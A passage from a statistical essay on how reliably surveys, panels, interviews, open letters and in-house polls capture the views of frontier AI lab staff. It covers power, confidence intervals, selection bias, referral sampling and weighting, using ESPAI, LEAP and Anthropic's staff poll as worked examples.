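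Pooling lab staff with other industry respondents makes a gap much harder to detect. If lab staff are a fifth of industry respondents, a 20-point gap between them and academics can appear as a 4-point gap between industry and academia. Detecting a 4-point gap with 80% power would take about 2,450 people in each sector. With around 424 industry respondents, ESPAI 2023 would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting it.

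If AI Impacts could label 90 of those 424 people as lab staff and compare them directly with 2,000 others, it would detect the 20-point gap about 96% of the time. So learning where existing respondents work would be more useful than recruiting 2,000 more people from industry, and probably much cheaper.

### Medians

Many ESPAI questions ask for a date or a probability, and researchers often summarize the answers with a median. Bland, in *Confidence interval for a median and other quantiles*, explains how to put an interval around one by ranking the answers. Each person in a random sample has an even chance of being below the true median, so the number of people below it behaves like the number of heads in *n* coin tosses. The 95% interval runs between the answers at these two positions, both rounded up:

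***n*/2 − 0.98 × √*n* and *n*/2 + 0.98 × √*n***

For 20 people, the positions are 5.6 and 14.4, so the interval runs from the 6th answer to the 15th. Imagine that 20 lab researchers give the following numbers of years until HLMI:

3, 4, 5, 5, 7, **8**, 10, 10, 10, 12, 15, 15, 20, 20, **25**, 30, 40, 50, 80, never

The median is 13.5 years and the interval is 8 to 25 years. An academic median of 20 years would fall well inside it.

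With seven people, the 95% interval for the median runs from the lowest answer to the highest. With five, even the full range would contain the true median slightly less than 95% of the time. AI Impacts would probably find about seven HLMI forecasts from lab staff in the sample it has already looked up by hand.

Real expert groups of this size have produced similarly wide intervals. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 forecasting study by Karger and colleagues in which 15 specialists in existential risk estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Their median was 4.75%, with an interval from 1.9% to 14%. The study calculated it by bootstrapping, or repeatedly drawing new samples from the answers and measuring how much the median varied.

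A narrow interval around a median can also be misleading, because so many people answer 5%. Suppose 400 lab staff answered the question about extremely bad outcomes in the same proportions as all ESPAI respondents. The interval would run from the 181st lowest answer to the 220th, all about 5%, so the median would look almost perfectly precise however much the other answers varied.

### Why averages jump around

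In Bland's example, which uses lung measurements from 57 medical students, the mean has a narrower interval than the median. This is common when values cluster around the middle and none are extreme. In forecasts about AI, however, a minority of respondents give very high figures. In a group of 20, one person answering 90% instead of 5% would raise the mean by more than four percentage points.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) asked 16 members of its technical staff how much the model increased their productivity. The estimates ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%. If all 16 gave an estimate, leaving out a single answer of 700% would reduce the mean to about 115%.

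The problem can be worse for dates, because some people answer "never". In 2023, Grace and colleagues recorded this answer as 100 million years. One such answer in the invented list of 20 forecasts would make the mean about five million years. Leaving it out would give a mean of 19 years but exclude the most skeptical respondent.

Grace and colleagues avoid this by averaging each person's probabilities instead of their dates. In a group of 20, one person can change the combined probability for any given year by at most five percentage points. ESPAI's combined forecast gives a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, an increase of about two points a year, so a five-point change would shift the 50% date by roughly two and a half years. With 1,714 forecasts, one person makes almost no difference.

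### When nobody says yes

Anthropic also asked the same 16 people whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software, and reported that none of them thought so. This leaves open how many of their colleagues might have said yes.

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give a formula for this situation, which often comes up in small medical trials where no patient has a side effect. If a share *π* of the population would say yes, the chance that *n* randomly chosen people all say no is (1 − *π*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *π* gives the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval:

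**upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)**

For 16 people the limit is about 17%, so up to one in six of the relevant staff could have disagreed with everyone in the sample. A common shortcut, the "rule of three", estimates the limit as 3 divided by the sample size. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends it for samples of more than 30. For 16 people it gives 19%, which is slightly too high.

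The same formula gives the sample size needed to show that a view is rare. A survey would need 59 respondents, all answering no, to rule out a share of 5% or more, and 299 to rule out a share of 1% or more.

The result of zero out of 16 is also open to question. Initially, 11 of the 16 said replacement was unlikely, three said it was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the five who hadn't said "unlikely" and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or were more pessimistic on reflection. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reports in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that one of the five never directly answered the question. It therefore considers the accurate result to be 15 people saying no and one not answering.

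The upper limit for zero out of 15 is 18%, so the missing answer hardly changes the calculation. The follow-up matters far more, because five yes answers out of 16 would give a Wilson interval of 14% to 56%, which barely overlaps with the range of 0% to 17% for none out of 16. In such a small sample, a decision about how to treat five people can matter more than sampling error.

### Looking at many questions at once

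At the 5% level, one comparison in 20 will look significant by chance when there is no true difference. If lab staff and academics held the same views on all 39 ESPAI tasks, comparing their answers on each task would still show a significant gap on about two. The chance of at least one such gap would be 86% if the results were independent.

Grace and colleagues compared the 2022 and 2023 forecasts for 39 milestones (HLMI, full automation, 32 tasks and five occupations), and 13 of the changes were significant at the 5% level. Chance would produce about two, so many of the 13 are probably real, but it is hard to say which. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each change would need a p-value below 0.0013, and only the change in the HLMI date meets that threshold. Six changes remain significant under the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which is more lenient because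 it limits the expected share of false findings instead of the chance of having any.

These comparisons used a much larger sample than the labs could provide. Correcting for multiple tests means each result needs stronger evidence, so a subgroup too small to reveal a 20-point gap in one test is even less likely to reveal it when someone runs 39. Researchers can best protect against this by choosing two or three questions before seeing the data and treating everything else as a lead to follow up.

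### Why significant gaps in small groups are often too big

Suppose lab staff differ from 2,000 other respondents by 10 percentage points on some question. With only 20 lab staff, the observed gap has to reach about 22 points to be statistically significant. A survey that detected the difference would therefore overstate it by more than a factor of two.

The next table shows what would happen if many surveys measured the same 10-point gap.

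| Lab staff in the sample | Surveys with a significant gap | Smallest significant gap | Average size of the significant gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 22 points | 28 points |
| 50 | 29% | 14 points | 18 points |
| 100 | 50% | 10 points | 14 points |
| 400 | 95% | 5 points | 10 points |

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this exaggeration a Type M (magnitude) error and a significant result in the wrong direction a Type S (sign) error. With 20 lab staff and a true gap of four points, about 16% of significant results would have the wrong sign, so a reader could conclude that lab staff were less worried than academics when they were slightly more worried.

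This affects some published results too. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, industry researchers trusted scientific associations less than academics did, but only 25 people in industry answered, so the true gap is probably smaller than the reported one. Partial pooling, which pulls estimates for small groups toward the overall average, can reduce this exaggeration.

Statisticians disagree about how to use these calculations. In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin recommend making them both before and after collecting data. The result depends on the size of the true gap, which nobody knows, and they describe finding a plausible value for it as the largest challenge. *Do “underpowered” tests “exaggerate” population effects?* (2022), a critical reply, accepts that an observed value can exceed one that good evidence has already shown to be correct, but argues that comparing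 the two is not an analysis of power. Lakens's *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool* (2025) notes that Gelman has since described the calculations as mainly rhetorical and said he would not use them in practice.

Outside evidence about the true gap for lab staff comes mostly from a few dozen interviews, so nobody can correct a published gap by a precise factor. The table is still useful for planning a survey. It shows that if the true gap is about 10 points and the survey includes only 20 lab researchers, any statistically significant gap it finds will be far too large.

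### What a nonsignificant result means

In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) warned medical researchers against misinterpreting non-significant results. People make the same mistake when they take "no significant difference" between two groups of researchers to mean that the groups agree.

Two of the milestones that Grace and colleagues tested show why the interval matters. Neither forecast changed significantly between 2022 and 2023. For AI beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds, the 95% interval for the change ran from about half a year later to one year earlier, which is good evidence that the forecast stayed nearly the same. For AI proving publishable mathematical theorems, the interval ran from about seven years later to seven years earlier, so the average forecast could have moved by several years without the test detecting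 it.

Grace and colleagues also report that time in the field had no significant effect on HLMI forecasts. They divided respondents into four groups of 36 to 65 people. About half the time, a comparison of the smallest group with the largest would miss a 20-point gap in the share who expect HLMI by a given year. A test for a steady trend across all four groups would do better, but the lack of a significant effect is weak evidence that newcomers and veterans agree.

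Showing that two groups are similar requires choosing the largest gap that wouldn't matter and then checking that the interval excludes anything larger. If readers would regard lab staff and other researchers as broadly in agreement when they differed by less than 10 points, the whole interval would have to lie within 10 points of zero in either direction. Even if the true gap were zero, a survey would need about 300 lab staff, along with 2,000 others, to have an 80% chance of producing such an interval. Detecting a real 10-point gap takes fewer lab staff, about 220.

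### Small populations

Frontier labs employ far fewer people than, say, the electorate that a political poll describes. It is tempting to think that a small sample must therefore be good enough. The *finite population correction* measures how much this helps. For a sample of *n* from a population of *N*, it multiplies the margin of error by

**√((*N* − *n*) ÷ (*N* − 1))**

If the labs had 5,000 technical staff, correcting for the population's finite size would reduce the margin of error for a sample of 90 by less than 1%. For a sample of 100 from a single lab with 1,000 technical staff, the correction would reduce it by 5%. The correction would halve the margin only if three quarters of the population answered.

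The correction becomes useful for a small team. If 16 randomly chosen members of a 20-person team all said no, at most the other four could disagree, and the 95% upper limit on the number who disagree would be one. *Missing data as data* makes a similar point that reports of no burglary from 99% of a city's residents are much stronger evidence than the same reports from only 10%. A survey that gets answers from nearly everyone on a team can support claims about that team, although the team may differ from the rest of the lab.

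### What changes without a random sample

ESPAI's respondents are authors who could publish, had a working email address and chose to answer. Chance still affects who responds, so the margins of error are useful as a minimum, but they don't include error from systematic differences between respondents and everyone else at the labs.

Suppose that 60% of all lab staff agree with some statement, but only 50% of those who publish and answer surveys do. A larger survey sample would give a more precise estimate of the 50%, not the 60%.

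| Lab staff in the sample | Margin of error | Chance that the 95% interval contains the true 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22 points | About 85% |
| 50 | 14 points | About 71% |
| 100 | 10 points | About 48% |
| 400 | 5 points | About 2% |

The selection bias is 10 points in every row. Recruiting 400 people instead of 20 makes the estimate less noisy, but it also makes the interval much more likely to exclude the true value. The smaller sample seems more reliable only because its margin of error, which is meant to cover sampling noise, is wide enough to cover the bias too.

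The formulas also assume that people respond independently. If someone on a team recommends the survey to colleagues who share her views, their answers add less information than answers from strangers. When respondents come in clusters of *m* people whose answers have a correlation of *ρ*, the effective sample size is *n* divided by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*. Fifty lab staff in clusters of five, with a correlation of 0.2, would provide about as much information as 28 independent respondents, so the margin of error would be 19 points instead of 14.

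Other errors come from the questionnaire and would remain even if everyone answered. In the Anthropic survey, the lowest probability staff could choose for replacing an entry-level researcher was "<50%". All 16 could therefore have chosen that answer while thinking the chance was 40%. METR also thought the survey might push staff toward rating the model as less capable, because its title and opening line referred to the safety threshold the company was trying to rule out. METR rated the small sample a minor issue and the coarse answer options a significant one.

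### How many people each kind of claim needs

The subgroup sizes in the next table assume a random sample, 80% power, and, for every gap, shares near one half. Comparisons with other researchers assume a group of 2,000 other researchers. The last column assumes that AI Impacts labels which respondents are lab staff, and it uses the estimate that 35 to 175 of them answered the ESPAI 2023 question that went to nearly everyone.

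| Claim about frontier-lab staff | Lab staff needed | Could ESPAI 2023 support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Some of them hold a view | One who reports it | Yes |
| Fewer than 5% hold a view, because nobody reports it | 59 | Possibly |
| They differ from other researchers by 30 points | About 22 | Yes, except on questions that few people got |
| They differ by 20 points | About 50 | Possibly |
| They differ by 10 points | About 220 | No |
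| They differ by 5 points | About 1,300 | No |
| They differ by less than 10 points | About 300 | No |
| Their views changed by 10 points between two surveys | About 390 in each survey | No |
| Five labs can be ranked, with neighbors 10 points apart | About 390 at each lab, or 670 with a Bonferroni correction | No |

Identifying a trend also requires the surveys to define the subgroup by the same companies and kinds of staff each time. Otherwise, the effect of adding one lab to the definition could be mistaken for a change of opinion.

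Selection bias can affect every claim except that some staff hold a view, which one honest report from a lab researcher is enough to prove. For the other claims, the numbers in the table are minimums. A survey with 400 lab staff could show a 10-point gap only because people with certain opinions were more likely to answer.

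## Surveys and statements that reach frontier-lab staff directly

Survey teams can find lab staff through colleagues, by reputation or with the companies' help, as several recent projects have done. This lets them include people whom a list of published authors would miss. But someone has to decide whom to approach, and that choice can shape the results as much as a conference's acceptance rules do.

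### A panel of invited experts

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a project in which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a standing panel of experts about AI since June 2025. The researchers looked for prominent people whom policymakers would be likely to consult, including "key technical staff" at frontier companies. The 339 experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people in industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy.

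Of the 76 industry members, 20 work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Field and colleagues' list of frontier companies includes xAI instead of Nvidia, which mainly makes chips.

The institute knows where these 20 people work and could report their answers separately, but its main comparison combines them with the other 56 people in industry. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the four types of expert, and those they did find were small and rarely statistically significant. This is some evidence against the common idea that people in the AI industry expect faster progress than everyone else.

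It is much weaker evidence about the labs, because their staff make up only about a quarter of the industry group. A 20-point gap at the labs would shrink to about 5 points for industry as a whole, and a comparison of 76 industry members with 76 computer scientists would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of detecting a gap that small. Comparing the 20 lab members directly with the 263 experts outside industry would avoid this dilution but reliably detect only gaps of more than 30 points.

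The groups may also differ slightly more than the summary suggests. The institute compared each pair of groups on every question where a higher or lower answer implied faster progress. Of these 408 comparisons, 32 were significant at the 5% level, which the institute describes as similar to the roughly 20 that chance would produce. If the comparisons were independent, 32 or more would occur about 1% of the time. But the same people answered all the questions, so the comparisons aren't independent and the excess could still be due to chance. The total doesn't show how many of the 32 involved industry.

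Not every panel member answers every survey. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts answered the second survey, 57 of them from industry. If the panel had the same members then, 75% of industry members took part, compared with 84% of the others. That gap could be due to chance, but it is in the same direction as the one in ESPAI. If lab members responded at the same rate as industry members overall, about 15 of the 20 answered.

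LEAP experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, while ESPAI respondents spent 16 minutes on a single survey. Lab researchers who agree to LEAP's time commitment are probably unusually interested in forecasting or unusually willing to discuss AI with outsiders.

### When experts predict one another

Some of LEAP's most interesting questions work poorly for comparing lab staff with others, because panelists answer them by predicting what the panel will think.

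In the first survey, panelists considered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. The institute initially reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. In a comment on *Introducing LEAP* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic pointed out that the institute had asked what share of panelists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the state of AI, not how likely each scenario was. The institute changed the wording of its report.

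Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports answers to a similar question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) from a survey in April and May 2026. Experts estimated the chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Their median estimate was 80%, and the median date, if it happens, was 2050.

Asking when a panel will accept that AGI has arrived is reasonable, since somebody has to judge it, but it probably makes the groups look more alike. Suppose a lab researcher expects AGI in 2030 but thinks most of the panel will take until 2036 to accept it. She should answer 2036. An economist who expects AGI in 2040, and thinks the panel will agree promptly, should answer 2040. Their answers differ by only four years, although their expectations for AGI differ by ten.

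Questions with an outside measure avoid this problem. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late-2025 survey in which experts forecast AI scores on a test of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of problems soon after the survey closed. If lab staff know more about what is coming, they should have done better than the rest of the panel on this kind of question.

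The published summary doesn't report whether they did. It covers the subject on which Field and colleagues found the labs and academia divided, but it gives one median for all experts, as does the summary of the 2026 survey. The institute plans to identify its most accurate forecasters and could fairly easily report accuracy by employer at the same time.

### What a panel can do that a single survey can't

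LEAP's main advantage for studying lab staff is that it returns to the same people. When a survey questions different people each time, part of any change comes from who happened to answer. A panel removes much of that noise. If *σ* is the spread of answers (their standard deviation), *n* the number of people and *ρ* the correlation between a person's earlier and later answers, the standard error of the average change is

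***σ* × √(2(1 − *ρ*) ÷ *n*)**

If panel members' answers in the two surveys are uncorrelated (*ρ* = 0), the standard error of the change is the same as for two separate samples. If *ρ* is 0.75, the standard error is half as large, so the panel needs only a quarter as many people. Detecting a 10-point change in lab staff's views would then take a panel of about 100 of them, instead of 390 in each separate sample. That is still five times as many lab staff as LEAP started with, and some of those have probably left. Of the roughly 400 experts and highly accurate forecasters on the starting panel, only 264 completed both the first survey and the one in spring 2026.

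A panel could also help explain why lab staff differ from academics, if they do. People who expect rapid progress may be more likely to join the labs, or working there may change people's minds. If a panelist moves from a university to OpenAI, the institute will have her forecasts from before and after the move. If her forecasts were already aggressive before the move, that would suggest selection. If they changed afterward by more than other panelists' did, that would suggest an effect of working at the lab. LEAP may have only a handful of such panelists, but an author survey can't make this comparison at all unless it links each person's answers over time.

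### A survey with a separate group for AI companies

Another project from the institute comes closer to isolating lab staff. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) treats employees of AI companies, recruited from organizations that develop frontier models, as one of five groups. The others are economists, policy researchers, the general public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

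A summary by the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) lists a small group of 52 AI industry and policy experts combined, alongside 69 economists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. If the 52 were evenly split, 26 would be from industry.

The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and annual economic growth of 2.5%. Karger and colleagues conclude that differences between the groups are small relative to disagreement within them.

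That conclusion is compatible with a gap that most readers would consider important. If two groups of equal size had average forecasts half a standard deviation apart, about 69% of the higher group would be above the lower group's average, yet the difference between the groups would account for only 6% of the total variation in the answers. Experts disagree so much about AI that almost any division into groups will explain little of the disagreement.

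Economic growth depends on regulation, investment and how quickly businesses adopt new tools, and researchers who train models have no special insight into any of these. Agreement between lab staff and economists about growth in 2030 is therefore weak evidence that they would agree about what next year's models can do.

Field's 2025 email survey of AI experts is also too small to give a reliable picture of frontier-lab staff's views. It had 111 respondents, so even if a quarter of them had worked at frontier labs, there would be only 28.

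### What 25 interviews can support

Lab staff who would ignore a questionnaire may agree to an interview, because interviewers can explain their study, promise anonymity and ask people to elaborate. Field and colleagues also let participants skip questions and review their quotes before publication. Even so, only 14% of the people they invited took part, about the same as ESPAI's response rate.

They found seven participants by searching for papers with terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion". They found another eight through workshops at NeurIPS and ICLR, including one on models that improve without human supervision, and the other ten through professional contacts and recommendations. These methods suit a study of how people think about automated AI research, but they favor people who already take the idea seriously enough to write about it, attend a workshop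 on it or agree to discuss it for 40 minutes.

All seven current lab employees said that colleagues regularly discussed AI systems improving themselves, while academics often said they had given it little thought. This could reflect a real difference between the workplaces, or it could come from how the researchers found people. Some of the contacts came from an AI safety training program. If most of the lab staff came that way and most of the academics came from paper searches, the study would partly be comparing people in a safety network with people found through their papers. Field and colleagues don't report how they found each participant.

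Field and colleagues used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to sort participants into categories based on their transcripts, such as those who expected labs to keep their best models internal. Their example prompt includes the participant's type of employer. Knowing that a speaker works at a frontier lab may change how a person or a model interprets a vague answer. Removing the label would be a simple improvement, though the conversation would often still reveal where the person worked. The study also doesn't check how often two people would put the same transcript in the same category.

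With groups this small, even a large gap between lab staff and academics could be due to chance. In a hypothetical case where six of the seven lab staff and three of the nine academics saw a clear path to automated AI research, the shares would be 86% and 33%, but Fisher's exact test, which suits very small groups, would give a p-value of 0.06.

Open-ended questions can show what reasons people give. One participant said that people inside the labs remember earlier objections to rapid progress that turned out to be false. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one said that raising the idea of an intelligence explosion risked ridicule. A questionnaire with fixed answers would probably have missed these explanations, but a larger survey could now test them.

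The views of the four former lab employees hint at which explanation is right. If seeing progress first-hand were enough to convince people, former staff should mostly agree with current staff, but their views were mixed. Doubters may be more likely to leave, or what former staff saw may be out of date. With four people, the result could easily be chance, but former staff are worth including in future surveys, particularly because they no longer answer to the company.

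Participants also tended to say that their colleagues held views similar to their own. The seven interviews are still weak evidence of what the participants' teams think, because people talk most with colleagues they agree with and tend to overestimate how widely others share their opinions.

### Following referrals through a hidden network

Field and colleagues asked participants to recommend other researchers, including people who might disagree with them. Social scientists call this *snowball sampling* and often use it for groups that have no membership list. It finds people efficiently, but the sample depends heavily on who the first participants were and whom they knew.

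*Respondent-driven sampling* is a stricter version that tries to correct for this. Sociologists developed it in the 1990s to study groups such as people who inject drugs. Researchers start with a few participants, called seeds, and give each a small number of invitations to pass on, often three. Everyone who joins gets the same number of invitations. They record who invited whom and ask each person how many members of the group they know.

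They need that last figure because well-connected people are more likely to get an invitation. To compensate, the researchers give each person a weight of one divided by their number of contacts. If *y* is 1 for someone who holds a view and 0 for someone who doesn't, and *d* is the person's number of contacts, the estimated share is

**sum of (*y* ÷ *d*) ÷ sum of (1 ÷ *d*)**

Suppose referrals reach 40 lab researchers. Twenty of them know 60 colleagues each, and 14 of those 20 expect some milestone within five years. The other 20 know 15 colleagues each, and six of them expect it. The unweighted share expecting the milestone is 50%. Weighting each answer by the inverse of the respondent's number of colleagues lowers the share to 38%, because the less connected researchers represent many others whom the referrals were unlikely to reach.

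The method works only under strong assumptions. People must know each other mutually, count their contacts reasonably well and choose among them more or less at random. The network must also be connected, so that invitations can eventually reach anyone, and the chains must be long enough for the choice of seeds to stop mattering.

How long that takes depends on how much people prefer to invite others who agree with them. Suppose half of lab staff are worried about AI, and all the seeds are worried. If each invitation goes to someone who agrees with the sender with probability *h*, the share of worried people in round *k* is 0.5 + 0.5 × (2*h* − 1)ᵏ.

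| Chance of inviting someone with the same view | Worried people in round 1 | Round 3 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 61% | 52% |
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 77% |

The true share is 50% in both rows. With a moderate preference for like-minded colleagues, six rounds nearly eliminate the effect of the seeds, but with a strong preference the sample is still badly skewed. Interview studies often stop after one round of recommendations, which does little to reduce the seeds' effect.

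Lab staff meet some of these assumptions. They know many of their colleagues, and researchers move between companies often enough to connect the major American labs. Staff at Chinese labs may have few ties to the American labs and would probably need their own seeds. Surveyors can also confirm fairly easily that someone works at a lab, for instance through a company email address, although people may prefer not to use one for an outside survey.

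The assumption least likely to hold is that people choose whom to invite at random. Someone with three invitations will probably give them to colleagues who enjoy discussing AI's future and can be trusted not to complain to a manager. Safety researchers may invite other safety researchers, and a team working on a secret model may have few outside contacts who know what its members do. Weighting responses by each person's number of contacts doesn't correct for these problems.

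The chains could also die out. If each person passes on three invitations and 14% of recipients accept, as in Field and colleagues' study, each participant brings in about 0.4 others on average. Ten seeds would produce only about 17 participants in total. For the sample to keep growing, recipients must accept more than a third of the invitations. People may well be more likely to accept a request from a trusted colleague than an email from a stranger, and a ten-minute questionnaire takes less effort than an interview. But the usual small payment for each successful referral is unlikely to motivate people on lab salaries.

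### Counting signatures

Far more identifiable frontier-company employees have expressed a view by signing public statements than in any other way. A copy of *Pacing the Frontier* from July 28, 2026, the day it appeared, lists 1,134 signatories, including 533 who worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Signatories from these four companies number several times the 36 to 180 lab staff who plausibly answered ESPAI 2023.

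The software developer Simon Willison quotes a count of 1,324 signatures in early August, and it later reached 1,386. But more than 80% of that total had signed by the end of the first day, so many had probably heard about the statement from the organizers or colleagues before it was public. Those contacts are unlikely to have covered every team equally.

Nobody has published how many employees saw the statement and decided not to sign. Without that figure, a count of signatures gives a minimum level of support and very little else. If nobody signs a statement they disagree with, then

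**signatures ÷ staff = share who saw it × share of those who agree × share of those who agree and then sign**

The count gives only the left-hand side of the formula. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the AI blogger thezvi, reproduces a calculation by Andrew Trask, who divided each company's signatures on the first evening by its employee count on LinkedIn. The last two columns below apply the formula to his figures, with invented values for the unknown shares.

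| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed | Share who agree, if half saw it and half of those who agreed signed | Share who agree, if half saw it and a quarter of those who agreed signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 39% | 78% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | 13% | 27% |
| Google / DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | 8% | 16% |

The figures also don't show how support for the statement compares across the companies. Even if 60% of staff at each of the three agreed with it, Anthropic's figure could be higher because the statement circulated more widely there or staff felt freer to sign.

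The denominators are also doubtful, because they cover all employees with a LinkedIn profile, not just technical staff. For Google, the denominator appears to be DeepMind's headcount, but the signatories include people from other parts of the company, including one in its cloud business. DeepMind's true share may therefore be lower than 1.9%.

Employers probably affected who signed. Anthropic's chief executive signed the statement, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This support makes signing safer for the companies' employees, and could even make it feel expected. thezvi noticed that staff of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, were conspicuously missing. They may disagree with the statement, may not have heard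 about it in time, or may have worried about their jobs.

In an earlier letter, from February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies' leaders to resist the Pentagon's demands over military uses of AI. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reports more than 160 signatures from Google. That is not far below the 191 Google signatures on the first day of *Pacing the Frontier*, even though the February letter asked employers to refuse a government customer. So some lab staff will take a public position without their employer's blessing, at least when they can sign anonymously, as that letter allowed.

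Anonymity seems to matter for the July statement too. About 24% of the first-day signatories (267 people) withheld their names. Some of them might have signed openly if that had been the only option, but a survey that can't guarantee anonymity would probably lose part of this group.

### What a signature means

The wording of *Pacing the Frontier* makes the signatures hard to use as survey answers. The statement calls for tools that could slow AI development, but not for a slowdown now. thezvi, who supports it, thinks the organizers drew this distinction so that people with different views could sign. A signature therefore doesn't show which of those views a person holds.

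The signatories' comments on *Pacing the Frontier* and elsewhere vary widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". His colleague Vie McCoy said she did not favor stopping, and Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, said he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories, told Fortune that they didn't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

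Even on timelines, the text commits its signatories to very little. It says that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", and an employee could agree that their company believes this without believing it themselves. Someone could sign in good faith whether they expected full automation in two years or in twenty.

thezvi takes the list as unmistakable evidence that many lab employees expect automated research to speed up soon and are terrified of the consequences. That is plausible for some of the people who left comments. In Nolan's article, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, sees "such strong consensus" across rival companies, but signatures from about 4% of the employees in Trask's count don't show a consensus. Even without a survey, the list does show that concern about the pace of AI development extends to senior scientists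 at several labs.

The names could also help measure how well author lists cover lab staff. A survey team could take the signatories with technical job titles and check how many had published at ESPAI's six venues in the previous year. If 100 out of 500 had, an author list would have missed about 80% of them. The result would probably understate the share missed across the labs as a whole, since the organizers seem to have concentrated on prominent people, who publish more than most. But the check would give an actual count without needing the companies' cooperation.

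### Polls by the labs themselves

Only the labs have complete lists of their own staff. A lab could survey a random sample of researchers from its payroll, including people who never publish, and count exactly how many declined. This would remove coverage error for that lab.

Polls in developers' own documents have so far been more modest. Anthropic polled 16 of its technical staff to check whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a safety threshold. Sixteen well-chosen people may be enough for that purpose, since they can identify tasks the model can't do.

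Such polls are also run by an employer with an interest in the answer, a problem that outside surveys avoid. Anthropic followed up with five of the 16, so it must have been able to connect answers to names. A follow-up can reveal that someone misunderstood a question, but staff also learn from it that an inconvenient answer may lead to a conversation with the company, which could influence what they say next time.

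An outside organization could collect the answers instead. The lab would supply only a random list of technical staff and would see only the totals. The published report would state how many people were invited and how many declined. The main obstacle is that a lab would have to agree in advance to publish whatever its staff said.

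## What weighting, bounds and better sampling can repair

The easiest repairs use the answers AI Impacts already has from 2,778 conference authors. Weighting can correct for some groups responding less often than others, and bounds can show how far a result could move if the majority who didn't respond were included. Learning more about frontier-lab staff requires a survey designed to reach them.

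### Counting some respondents more than others

*Weighting* makes each respondent count as more or less than one person, so that the sample matches the known make-up of a population. The simplest weight is

**weight = group's share of the population ÷ group's share of the respondents**

*Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a survey of Middlebury College students, weighted respondents to match the mix of majors in the college's records. Nobody has such records for AI researchers, but a survey team can weight respondents to match its own invitation list.

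For ESPAI 2023, assume again that a quarter of the people who didn't respond worked in industry.

| Group | Share of the author list | Share of respondents | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 23.5% | 15.3% | 1.54 |
| Everyone else | 76.5% | 84.7% | 0.90 |

Suppose that 50% of industry respondents agree with some statement, compared with 60% of everyone else. Overall agreement would be 58.5% without weights and 57.6% with them. Weighting raises industry's share of the total by only about eight percentage points, so even a ten-point gap between the sectors changes the overall figure by less than one point. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome wouldn't change, because it is 5% in both industry and academia, and combining two groups with the same median gives that median whatever the weights.

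A commenter on AI Impacts' announcement of the results asked for weighting and guessed that it would have only small effects. In other surveys, the effects have mostly been small. The main results at Middlebury held with and without weights. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), in which 6,749 scientists rated research ideas written by AI, weighted each person by the inverse of their estimated chance of responding, so someone with a 10% chance counted twice as much as someone with a 20% chance. This barely changed the main results, which isn't surprising, since respondents and non-respondents looked alike on everything the team had measured.

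Weights matter more when a group is both badly underrepresented and different in its views. In Karger and colleagues' survey, only 26% of the economists who took part had more than 20 years of experience, compared with 57% of those on their list, and economists from North America were also underrepresented. Weighting by experience and continent left the median forecast of US economic growth in 2030 at 2.5%, but lowered the forecast for 2050 under rapid AI progress from 4% to 3.5%. The team did not weight its smaller groups, including AI industry staff, and cautioned that their results describe only the people recruited.

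### What weights cost

Weighting makes an estimate noisier, because the result depends more heavily on the few people with large weights. The *design effect* measures this loss. For *n* respondents with weights *w*, it is approximately

***n* × sum of *w*² ÷ (sum of *w*)²**

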